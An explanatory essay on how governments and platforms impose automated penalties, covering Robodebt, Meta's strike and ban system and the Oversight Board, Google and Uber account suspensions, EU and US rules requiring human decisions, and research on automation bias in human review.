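A pilot can show whether a system's evidence is good enough if someone already knows the right answer in each case. A pilot that measures only the debts raised will make false debts look like successes. Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The department could have run a better test using files it had already reviewed. According to extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year. They could have taken 1,000 Newstart recipients whose fortnightly earnings they had established from payslips and recalculated those earnings by averaging. Only about 5% of such recipients had a stable income, so the averages would probably have been wrong for about 950 of them. Officials could have discovered this in days, without sending any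 letters.

The test cases should include the people a method is most likely to misjudge, and a random sample to show how common mistakes are.

| System | What it had | What it needed to establish | Cases to include in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Casual workers and new students |
| MiDAS | Quarterly wages | Work in a claimed week and an intention to deceive | People who lost a job in mid-quarter |
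| Phone camera | A photograph | A phone in the driver's hand | Drivers scratching their heads |
| Shop watchlist | A similar face and an incident report | The same person and a real theft | Lookalikes and customers who paid |

A small test can miss an error rate that matters at scale. If a system sanctions none of 300 innocent people in a random sample, its true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 433,000 innocent people would receive more than 4,000 wrongful debts. The agency should expand the system in stages and check a new sample at each stage.

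Warnings can serve as a second stage. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*, from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, explains that drivers caught by Victoria's new phone and seatbelt cameras received only advisory letters until full enforcement began in July 2023. An agency can use such a period to invite objections and correct mistakes before anyone loses money. It still has to check a random sample, because people have less reason to dispute a letter that costs them nothing.

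The agency should also decide in advance what error rate would stop the launch. Australia's government included the expected savings in its May 2015 budget, two months before Robodebt began, so abandoning the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere.

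## Choosing the penalty on online platforms

A platform can correctly identify a violation and still choose the wrong penalty. Penalties on social media range from a warning to the permanent loss of an account, along with the photographs, contacts and customers attached to it. Under the principle of proportionality, a penalty should be no more severe than its purpose requires, and its harm should not outweigh its benefit. A platform can follow that principle only if it has penalties of varying severity to choose from.

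### Strikes and immediate bans at Meta

Meta can permanently ban a Facebook or Instagram account after it accumulates strikes, or immediately after a single violation that Meta judges serious enough. Strikes are recorded violations that count towards a heavier penalty.

When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike, depending on the severity of the violation, the context and the age of the post. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, most violations don't count if the post is more than 90 days old, but the limit for more severe ones is four years. All strikes expire after a year. If Meta removes several posts together without having notified the user of each removal, it may count them as one strike, which is sensible because the user hasn't yet been warned.

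On Facebook, the penalties for most violations grow with the number of strikes, as Meta's *Restricting accounts* explains.

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2–6 | Loss of some features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | 1 day without posting or commenting |
| 8 | 3 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

More severe violations can also bring limits on advertising or live video from the first strike. Meta closes accounts that reach either of two thresholds, one for ordinary strikes and one for severe strikes, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the outside body that Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta's pages on strikes give no firm number for either threshold.

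In 2023, Meta began responding more gently to early violations, having previously been quick to impose month-long blocks. Monika Bickert, its vice president of content policy, conceded that some well-meaning people had ended up in "Facebook jail" without understanding what they had done, or because Meta had made a mistake. She argued that explaining a removal prevented repeat violations better than a quick block (Fortune, 2023). Meta now also lets people erase a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short exercise about the rule. Between January and April 2025, Meta removed content from more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users for a first violation of this kind.

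A strike system protects people well against occasional mistakes, but not against repeated ones. Suppose a platform closes accounts at five strikes, and its software wrongly removes 1 in 1,000 posts by people who follow the rules. If the mistakes are independent, someone who posts 200 times a year has about an 18% chance of at least one false strike in a year, but only about a 1 in 440,000 chance of five. If the software misreads that person's dialect in 1 post out of 50, they would get four false strikes a year on average and have a 37% chance of five or more.

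The immediate ban has no such buffer. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy uses it for "egregious harms", including threats that Meta reports to the police. The standard example is posting child sexual exploitation material. Under *Disabling accounts*, Meta may also act on signals such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to a group it removed for exploitation. These signals are weaker evidence than a post, because someone may have joined a group long before other members misused it.

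Meta may also close accounts that have the same owner as a banned account, or that are closely linked to a network that breaks the rules. This stops a banned person from carrying on under another name, but it also extends any mistaken ban to the person's other accounts.

### The gap on Instagram

Meta counts strikes on Instagram too, but the restrictions in the table apply only to Facebook. On Instagram, Meta blocks accounts from broadcasting live for set periods. It told the Oversight Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its policies, so the next serious penalty is permanent closure. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that Instagram may also stop recommending an account to other users.

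Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do. Someone who posts abusive pictures to 900 followers therefore loses nothing when Meta takes live video away. The Board proposed a read-only mode instead, in which people could still open their accounts but could not post for a set time. This would stop the violation and give them a reason to change before they lose their accounts. It would hurt a business that depends on daily posts, but far less than closing its account would.

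### The Board's first account case

The Board published its first decision on a permanent ban on 4 June 2026. In 2025 Meta had closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and the company referred the case to the Board with five of the account's posts. Two showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. A third called her a "whore" and claimed, without evidence, that she had engaged in sexual activity with a public figure. Another used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The last showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, claimed that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

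Meta found the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there, and they twice passed her complaints to internal teams. The first team removed the sexual accusation and added a strike, but left the bullseye posts up. The second recognised the threats and closed the account, along with others belonging to the same user, two of which had posted about her. By then Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but these restrictions only stopped live broadcasts. The account was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it.

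The Board applied the international human rights test for limits on free expression, which requires a clear rule, a legitimate aim, and a necessary and proportionate measure. It upheld the ban because the bullseye posts were credible threats to shoot the journalist and could encourage the account's followers to attack her. The posts contributed nothing to public debate that might have justified keeping them, and the user had ignored repeated warnings. The Board concluded that permanently closing the account was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

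The Board heard from the journalist, who described stalking and many threats from the user's followers, but it had no statement from the user. It also withheld details to protect her. Before the decision, the digital-rights group SMEX (2026) complained that Meta and the Board had given so few facts that it was hard to judge whether the ban was right. The final decision describes the posts much more fully, including a bullseye placed over someone's face, which readers can judge with little context.

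Meta had never tried a long suspension, so it is unclear how the Board knew that one would not have worked. But if a suspension had failed, the journalist would have been the one at risk.

The Board was much more critical of Meta's general approach to bans. It found that:

- Meta had left the journalist exposed for too long, and a target without contacts at the company would have had no recourse;
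- the delay had also deprived the user of chances to understand his violations and stop;
- the rules were spread over several pages and contradicted each other, with 30-day restrictions starting after five strikes on one page and ten on another;
- users could not easily tell an "egregious" violation, which brings an immediate ban, from a "severe" strike;
- reviewers relied on factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", which could lead them to different results in similar cases;
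- for grave violations Meta had nothing between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system, even where mitigating facts made a long suspension more suitable.

The account's earlier violations included some under Meta's policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and other users report losing their accounts at once for violations in that category. Meta may have had good reasons to treat this account's violations as less serious, but an outsider could not have predicted that it would.

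More than 750 public comments met the Board's conditions. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had permanently closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's support service, and said that Meta then banned that account for evading the first ban. People who feel wronged are the most likely to write, so the comments can't show what share of bans is mistaken. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta closes billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons.

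Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. Under these principles, which also cover notices and appeals, platforms should publish their thresholds, explain which violations lead to an immediate ban, and offer several levels of penalty. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, though it has no standing power to accept such cases from users.

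In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta promised in January to carry out the Board's decision, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked in October whether Meta would adopt the Board's proposals and got no answer, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026). Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* quotes updates in which Meta describes some recommendations as "implementing in part". Those updates presumably concern earlier cases, because the June decision made no recommendations.

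### The ban waves of 2025 and 2026

Nearly 67,000 people had signed a petition against wrongful account bans by October 2026. Their complaints differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

Meta has admitted that it wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on 17 October 2026, during nationwide demonstrations shortly before the midterm elections. It first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later it said that a tool using the AI model Claude had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, and that its security system had mistaken this for bot traffic. An automated review found the error after about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, and the account was offline for about 90 minutes. The organisers replied that the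 explanation "still doesn't add up", according to The Straits Times' *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*. They also alleged that Meta had restricted related posts, which it has not conceded. Limiting automated reading would probably have dealt with the traffic without taking the account offline.

Reporters have found that Meta restored some accounts after outsiders intervened. According to The Next Web, Meta banned the community organiser Athenia Rodney over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized her accounts. She provided identity documents and complained to the FTC, but did not get her accounts back until the *New York Times* took up her case. In such cases, a restoration is fairly good evidence of a mistake, because Meta would be unlikely to return an account it still believed was spreading child abuse material. In New Zealand,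 a government ministry forwarded 457 matters to Meta on behalf of about 192 people and businesses, but Meta did not tell the ministry how many accounts it restored.

RNZ sent Meta the stories of five users, and Meta replied that it had reactivated all the accounts, though two users said they were still locked out. One of the five, the nutrition coach Jane Ross-Davie, had lost all her accounts for nine months. She says Meta eventually told her the trigger was her toddler running around on a beach. She didn't object to Meta flagging the content, but thought it should "remove it, rather than remove all my accounts".

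In other cases, the only evidence that users are innocent is their own word. Journalists at Scripps News obtained federal records in which people across the United States complained that Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. The wedding photographer Stan McDowall received a notice citing Meta's rule against exploiting others for profit, which covers sex trafficking and forced labour. He suspects that Meta's software misread his post looking for a paid babysitter, but Meta has not confirmed this. Meta charged him NZ$1,319 for advertisements that he could no longer pause.

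Hacked users say they are punished for what the hacker did. Lauren Anderson of Denver received an email about a login from New York while she was asleep, and within hours Meta had permanently closed her account. Her husband later found unfamiliar logins in the downloaded data, as well as signs that somebody had uploaded illegal images during an identity check. If so, the detector may have been right about the images, but the penalty fell on the wrong person. When a login from a new place comes just before a violation, the platform should lock the account and verify its owner before assigning blame.

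Platforms can close linked accounts together. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez, who found in May that Meta had blocked the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment-rental project. He attributes this to their link with his Facebook account, which Meta had already removed for reasons he says he never learned. In March, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected similar reports of Facebook and Instagram accounts closing at the same moment, first from the Philippines and then from several other countries, but its sources were users' posts on Reddit.

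A link between accounts can also be false. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that spammers had attached Instagram accounts to strangers' Facebook profiles and then broken the rules, which led Meta to ban the strangers too. SiliconANGLE could not determine how the spammers had attached the accounts. A platform should therefore treat a link as a reason to examine the second account, and close that account only if it finds a violation there or good evidence that the same person is using it to get around a ban.

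### The case for acting at once

Meta says that it bans people only for persistent violations or severe safety risks, and that its AI tools now make fewer mistakes than human moderators. There is also a strong argument for immediate bans, because each further copy of child abuse material harms the child again, and a death threat may lead to an attack before the user reaches a second strike. In the journalist's case, ten restrictions changed nothing. A warning could also prompt an offender to move victims to another service or delete evidence.

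This argument justifies blocking the account at once. But a complete one-day lock protects a victim that day as well as a permanent ban does, and the platform can make the lock permanent after a review.

The review is especially important for grave violations because they are rare, so the share of flags that are correct can be lowest where the penalty is heaviest. A false accusation of child exploitation can also damage someone's reputation long after they get their account back.

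### Google's suspension of a developer

On 28 November 2026, a developer known as Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Google alleged in its notice that the account was one of several used to violate its policies and might be the work of a bot. Starting on 24 October 2027, Google would consider deleting the account.

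Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension a mistake. Its automated systems, which look for signs of hijacking or abuse, had produced a false positive unrelated to the use of its AI tools. ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) reports that Noah thought the account's long inactivity, followed by the activation of a gift trial, had triggered fraud detection.

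The case alarmed other developers because one Google login can control a person's email, photographs, files and access to other companies' services. The email address may also receive password resets for their other accounts. Noah said this was a secondary account, so he probably lost less than most people would. Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google froze his Google Payments account because of a failed attempt to pay for fried chicken. He said the freeze stopped his advertising income and led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators. He did not say he had lost his whole Google account, and Google has not publicly confirmed his explanation.

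Google promised fewer false positives and, from 1 December, much wider use of text-message codes to unlock accounts. According to its statement in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning first and lose only that service. This rule is proportionate for misuse of an AI tool, but it wouldn't have helped Noah, whose suspension came from the security system.

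A text-message code suits a suspected hijacking because the owner can prove control of a phone number in seconds. It is weaker evidence against an accusation of abuse, because an abuser can also prove control of a phone number. RBC-Ukraine's *Google розширює відновлення акаунтів через SMS* notes that the codes will not work in every case, and users need to have linked a number beforehand. Noah also had a viral post and a reply from a Google DeepMind employee, while most people have only the appeal form.

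### Building a range of penalties

| Penalty | What it stops | What an innocent person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Violations by people who did not know the rule | Almost nothing, unless it counts as a strike |
| Feature limit | One kind of misuse, such as abusive live video | That feature |
| Read-only mode | New posts and comments | The ability to publish |
| Timed suspension | All use for a set period | Contacts and income for that period |
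| Permanent ban | All use, unless the person opens another account | Everything that depends on the account |

A platform should choose the mildest penalty that would stop the violation. Limiting a feature stops the violation only if the person misused that feature, so a ban on live video is a poor response to abusive pictures. A timed penalty ends by itself, so even people who never appeal get their accounts back.

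The platform also has to decide how many services the penalty covers. Someone who misuses a coding tool should not lose email for it. A short lock on the whole login is reasonable when the platform suspects a hijacking, because a thief with access to the email could take over everything else. If a lock prevents owners from managing paid services, the platform should pause the charges. McDowall's advertisements kept running although he could not answer the customers they attracted.

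A platform cannot fully undo a mistaken penalty once it has deleted the person's data. Meta told the English teachers banned in March that it would permanently delete all their information and that they could not request another review. Google says it does not delete emails, photographs or files while an account is temporarily locked, but Noah's notice gave a date for possible deletion. Platforms should keep the data until every route of appeal has closed, and let people download their own files in the meantime. The download should leave out illegal material. Anderson and her husband were appalled to find that Meta had sent them the images they say a hacker uploaded.

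### Repeat offenders under Article 23 of the DSA

In the European Union, Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must warn them first and suspend them for a reasonable period. It has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

- the number of illegal items within a given time;
- their share of everything the person posted in that time;
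- how serious they were and what consequences they had;
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell.

The second factor matters most for busy accounts. Five counterfeits among 500 listings may be mistakes in buying stock, while five among six suggest that the seller deals mainly in counterfeits. A system that counts only strikes cannot distinguish the two sellers. The platform must also explain in its terms how it makes these assessments and how long suspensions last.

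When people frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, the same article requires platforms to warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. This would help Marta if a competitor kept reporting her genuine radios as fakes.

Article 23 of the DSA exempts most small firms and covers only manifestly illegal content. Many bans are for breaking a platform's own rules, such as those on nudity, which Article 14 requires platforms to enforce proportionately. Article 23 also does not rule out immediate bans. The DSA's recitals allow stricter measures for manifestly illegal content related to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, if the platform's terms provide for them.

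Instagram has no timed suspensions, which fits poorly with a law that makes them the standard response to repeated illegal posts. Meta's statement to the Board concerned violations of its own policies, so the company may have a separate procedure for illegal content in the EU.

### One mistake under two penalty ladders

Suppose Ana, a swimming teacher, finds most of her pupils through a social network. She posts an innocent photograph of a children's lesson, and the software flags it and closes her account. While the account is closed, she loses €60 a day in bookings and pays €5 a day for advertisements she can't stop. An appeal takes 30 days, and by then she has permanently lost another €500 from pupils who went elsewhere. The wrongful ban costs her 30 × 65 + 500 = €2,450, even if her appeal succeeds.

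The first penalty ladder starts with a warning, then removes live video, then bans the user permanently. Grave violations lead to an immediate ban. The second ladder adds a week in read-only mode and a 30-day suspension before the ban. For grave violations, it locks the account for one day, pauses the advertisements and sends the case to a reviewer. Pupils can still find Ana's page while her account is in read-only mode, so she loses only €20 a day.

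| How the platform treats the photograph | Cost under the first ladder | Cost under the second ladder |
|---|---|---|
| As a first strike | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| As the next strike after losing live video | €2,450 | €140 |
| As a grave violation | €2,450 | about €183 on average |

For the last figure, we assume that the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false accusations, after which Ana is banned and has to appeal as before. Her average cost is €60 + 0.05 × €2,450 = €182.50.

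If the platform flags 1,000 accounts for grave violations and 100 of the owners are innocent, the first ladder costs those 100 people €245,000 in total, and the second costs them €18,250. The reviews cost the platform about €5,000, at ten minutes each and €30 an hour.

The second ladder also puts victims at risk. If reviewers wrongly clear 5% of the 900 real offenders, 45 dangerous accounts come back. A second reviewer could check the roughly 140 cases the first one clears, which would take about 23 hours. If the two make mistakes independently, the second reviewer would catch about 43 of the 45 offenders but would also wrongly hold up about five more innocent people.

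## Putting a person into the decision

Ana's account reopened after a day because a reviewer looked at her photograph and was free to disagree with the software. Many laws and company policies require such a reviewer, but an employee's name on a file doesn't show that the employee thought about the case. The legal requirements are strongest for drivers and couriers, who can suddenly lose their work by deactivation, the closing of the account through which they get jobs.

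### Uber's fraud reviews in court

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case involved four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange brought the appeal in support of the drivers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

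Uber argued that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then examined each case. They had instructions to consider facts besides the software's results before confirming or ruling out fraud. The two had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. This procedure is more careful than those many platforms have on paper, and the lower court had accepted it. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

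For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome. The risk team worked in Kraków, and nobody had asked these drivers for their side. The court also had no examples or figures of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and a temporary block and basing its decision on that conversation. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the manual checks were much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the three closures as solely automated decisions that breached Article 22 of the GDPR. It ruled differently on the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

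Uber lost because it could not show what the Kraków staff had done with the files, though the court did not establish that they had ignored them. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of it. An interview is an imperfect test, since an employee can hold one after making up their mind or study a file properly without one. But an employee who sees only a driver's route may never learn that the driver took a detour because a bridge was closed.

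In the related cases, the court also counted the allocation of rides, the calculation of prices, driver ratings and "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions. Ola and Uber used such scores and "earnings profiles" to allocate work and set pay, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. That title is misleading, since the rulings concerned data protection. A driver with a poor score can lose income long before anyone considers closing the account. Eight months later, the EU Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in *SCHUFA*.

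Another Dutch case went further on the remedy. In April 2021 the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reopen drivers' accounts within a week, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. Uber had not appeared, so the court heard only the drivers' side and the ruling is a weak precedent.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers with no human involvement between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber plans to appeal. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator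 fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would come to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that count leaves out the other years and all temporary suspensions. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover so that it would be large enough for a company of that size to notice.

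### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent or contractual necessity. It also protects the self-employed, which is important because platforms classify most of their workers as self-employed, as CMS's *From gig to guarantee* notes.

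The people who oversee the software need competence, training and the authority to overrule it. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Without this protection, approving every flag would be the safest way for employees to keep their jobs, because anyone who overrules fraud software will occasionally let a real fraudster back in.

The platform must give workers written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation if correction is impossible. A driver who earns €90 a day, six days a week, could still lose €1,080 while waiting for the reply.

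The human-decision rule makes emergencies harder to handle. If a thief takes over a driver's account at three in the morning, the platform needs somebody awake to suspend it, because Article 10 makes no exception for urgent cases. Large platforms can afford a night shift more easily than small ones. A check that pauses a single job until the driver confirms their identity might not count as a suspension, but courts have not yet decided when a check becomes one.

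Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, as 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

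A directive binds governments, and a worker normally can't enforce it against a private company until a national law implements it. Until then, drivers in the late countries must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission can take those countries to court. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing the directive on whistle-blowers. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, quoted by Europinione, was not especially alarmed by the delays where elections had intervened. She was more worried that Czechia might use the new law to weaken the protection of other workers.

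### California and Seattle

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. If that person cannot corroborate the result, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it.

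National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. If a human reviewer finds in the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot discipline the employee based on that report.

The reviewer finds the mistake in this example because the file contains information the software didn't have. The law also lets reviewers corroborate a result with the same data the software used, which will catch far fewer mistakes. A Michigan official who recalculated a worker's average wages would have got the same false result as MiDAS. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" and covered deactivation as well as dismissal, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

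The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the software was only one of several considerations. The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring and promotion and applied to independent contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. The new law probably leaves out most ride-hailing drivers, because California treats them as contractors.

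Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance has applied since 1 January 2025 to companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide. A company must have a person review each deactivation and give the worker the records it relied on. It must also give 14 days' notice, except in cases of egregious misconduct. It may not deactivate someone solely because of average customer ratings, which the Dutch authority says Uber did in Europe. The notice period gives workers a chance to answer while they still have an income, much as *Goldberg* did for people on welfare.

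### A courier and a face check

In 2021, Uber told Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, about "continued mismatches" and closed his Uber Eats account. The app had been asking him for selfies several times a day, and its face check had failed to match them to his profile picture. He brought a race discrimination claim, supported by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. Uber settled with a payment in March 2024, by which time he had returned to work on the platform.

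Uber said that its checks included robust human review and that automated face verification was not the reason Manjang lost access. The case was settled, so no tribunal decided who was right. Either a person compared the pictures and made the same mistake as the software or trusted its result, or nobody compared them, despite Uber's policy. Manjang could not tell which had happened, and neither could the Commission without Uber's records.

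### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Even reviewers with full authority may be unable to judge a flag because they don't know the reason for it. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

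An official in that position can't test the suspicion, so they will naturally look for anything wrong with the file. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of all families have a small fault in their paperwork, and that the software flags 3% of foreign families and 1% of Dutch ones. Among 10,000 families in each group, officials would find faults in 75 foreign files and 25 Dutch ones. Each finding would be correct, but foreign families would lose benefits three times as often even though their paperwork was no worse, and no official would see this pattern in a single file.

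The penalty made the harm much greater. For years the tax administration reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

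The model was only one cause. Officials also separately investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies, and the strict reading of the law would have ruined families however the administration had selected them. But the human reviewers failed to notice when a flag had no good reason behind it, which was the one task the system needed them for.

### Experiments on automation bias

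Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice automation bias. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested it with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some were given a system that discriminated, and others were given one programmed to be fair. Participants followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. They were also biased when they decided without AI.

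One possible explanation is that no single recommendation looked discriminatory. If a system repeatedly prefers a man to a woman with slightly less experience, a reviewer can find each choice reasonable, and the pattern appears only in the totals. Reviewers of individual cases will struggle to detect this kind of error, so the error rates by group described earlier are a better safeguard.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice,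 a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. The sample is small, and a doctor with a real patient might take more care or might have less time.

People also seem less likely to overrule software when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they reported, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many organisations create the same incentive by asking for a written justification only when a reviewer overrules the software. A fairer form would ask for a sentence of explanation either way.

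Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. People may therefore defer to advice in general rather than to machines in particular, but that would not help someone whose reviewer defers. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The civil servants, who were studied shortly after the childcare benefits affair, did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that the affair had made them more alert to discrimination.

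In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions by staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and family records, whereas the Dutch officials had a score without reasons.

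### Whether oversight legitimises bad tools

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software in government. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as detecting and overruling bad recommendations. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and answer critics by pointing to the official who signs off on the tool's decisions. If the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

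Green would put the duty on the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In the Dutch case, the tax administration would have had to test whether officials could recognise a baseless flag. A trial with a few hundred files whose correct outcome was already known would probably have shown that they could not.

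One reply is that oversight works when reviewers can see the evidence. The hotline staff corrected some false scores, and Queensland's reviewers reject about 96% of the images the camera software selects. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency with such results could use them as evidence that its oversight works. A harder objection is that a small agency may not have the money or staff for an experiment, and that the existing process, with no software, may be making more mistakes in the meantime.

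Another worry is that legislators, if convinced that human oversight rarely works, might drop the requirement and permit full automation instead of banning the tools. A court can at least question the person who signs a decision, however careless that person was. The Uber case supports both sides, because the judges recognized that the review was symbolic, but only for drivers who had the support to appeal, and about two years after the first ruling.

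Experiments suggest Green is right that requiring a person to be present is worth little unless somebody tests what that person contributes. That is a reason to write the test into the rule, which can still require a person.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

The dispute so far has been about whether people catch errors, but some argue that a human should decide serious penalties even if software would make fewer mistakes.

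The argument from dignity is that someone about to lose their home or their work should be able to put their case to a being who can understand what that means. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a version of this argument, that in a democracy judges should be people who could themselves stand before a judge, which software never could. Discretion is a more practical reason to involve a person. The people who wrote a rule can't foresee every case, and an official can decline to apply it where the result would be absurd. Florida caseworkers could have helped relatives applying for a child in this way if the form had let them. A third reason is accountability, which requires somebody who can be questioned, disciplined or voted out.

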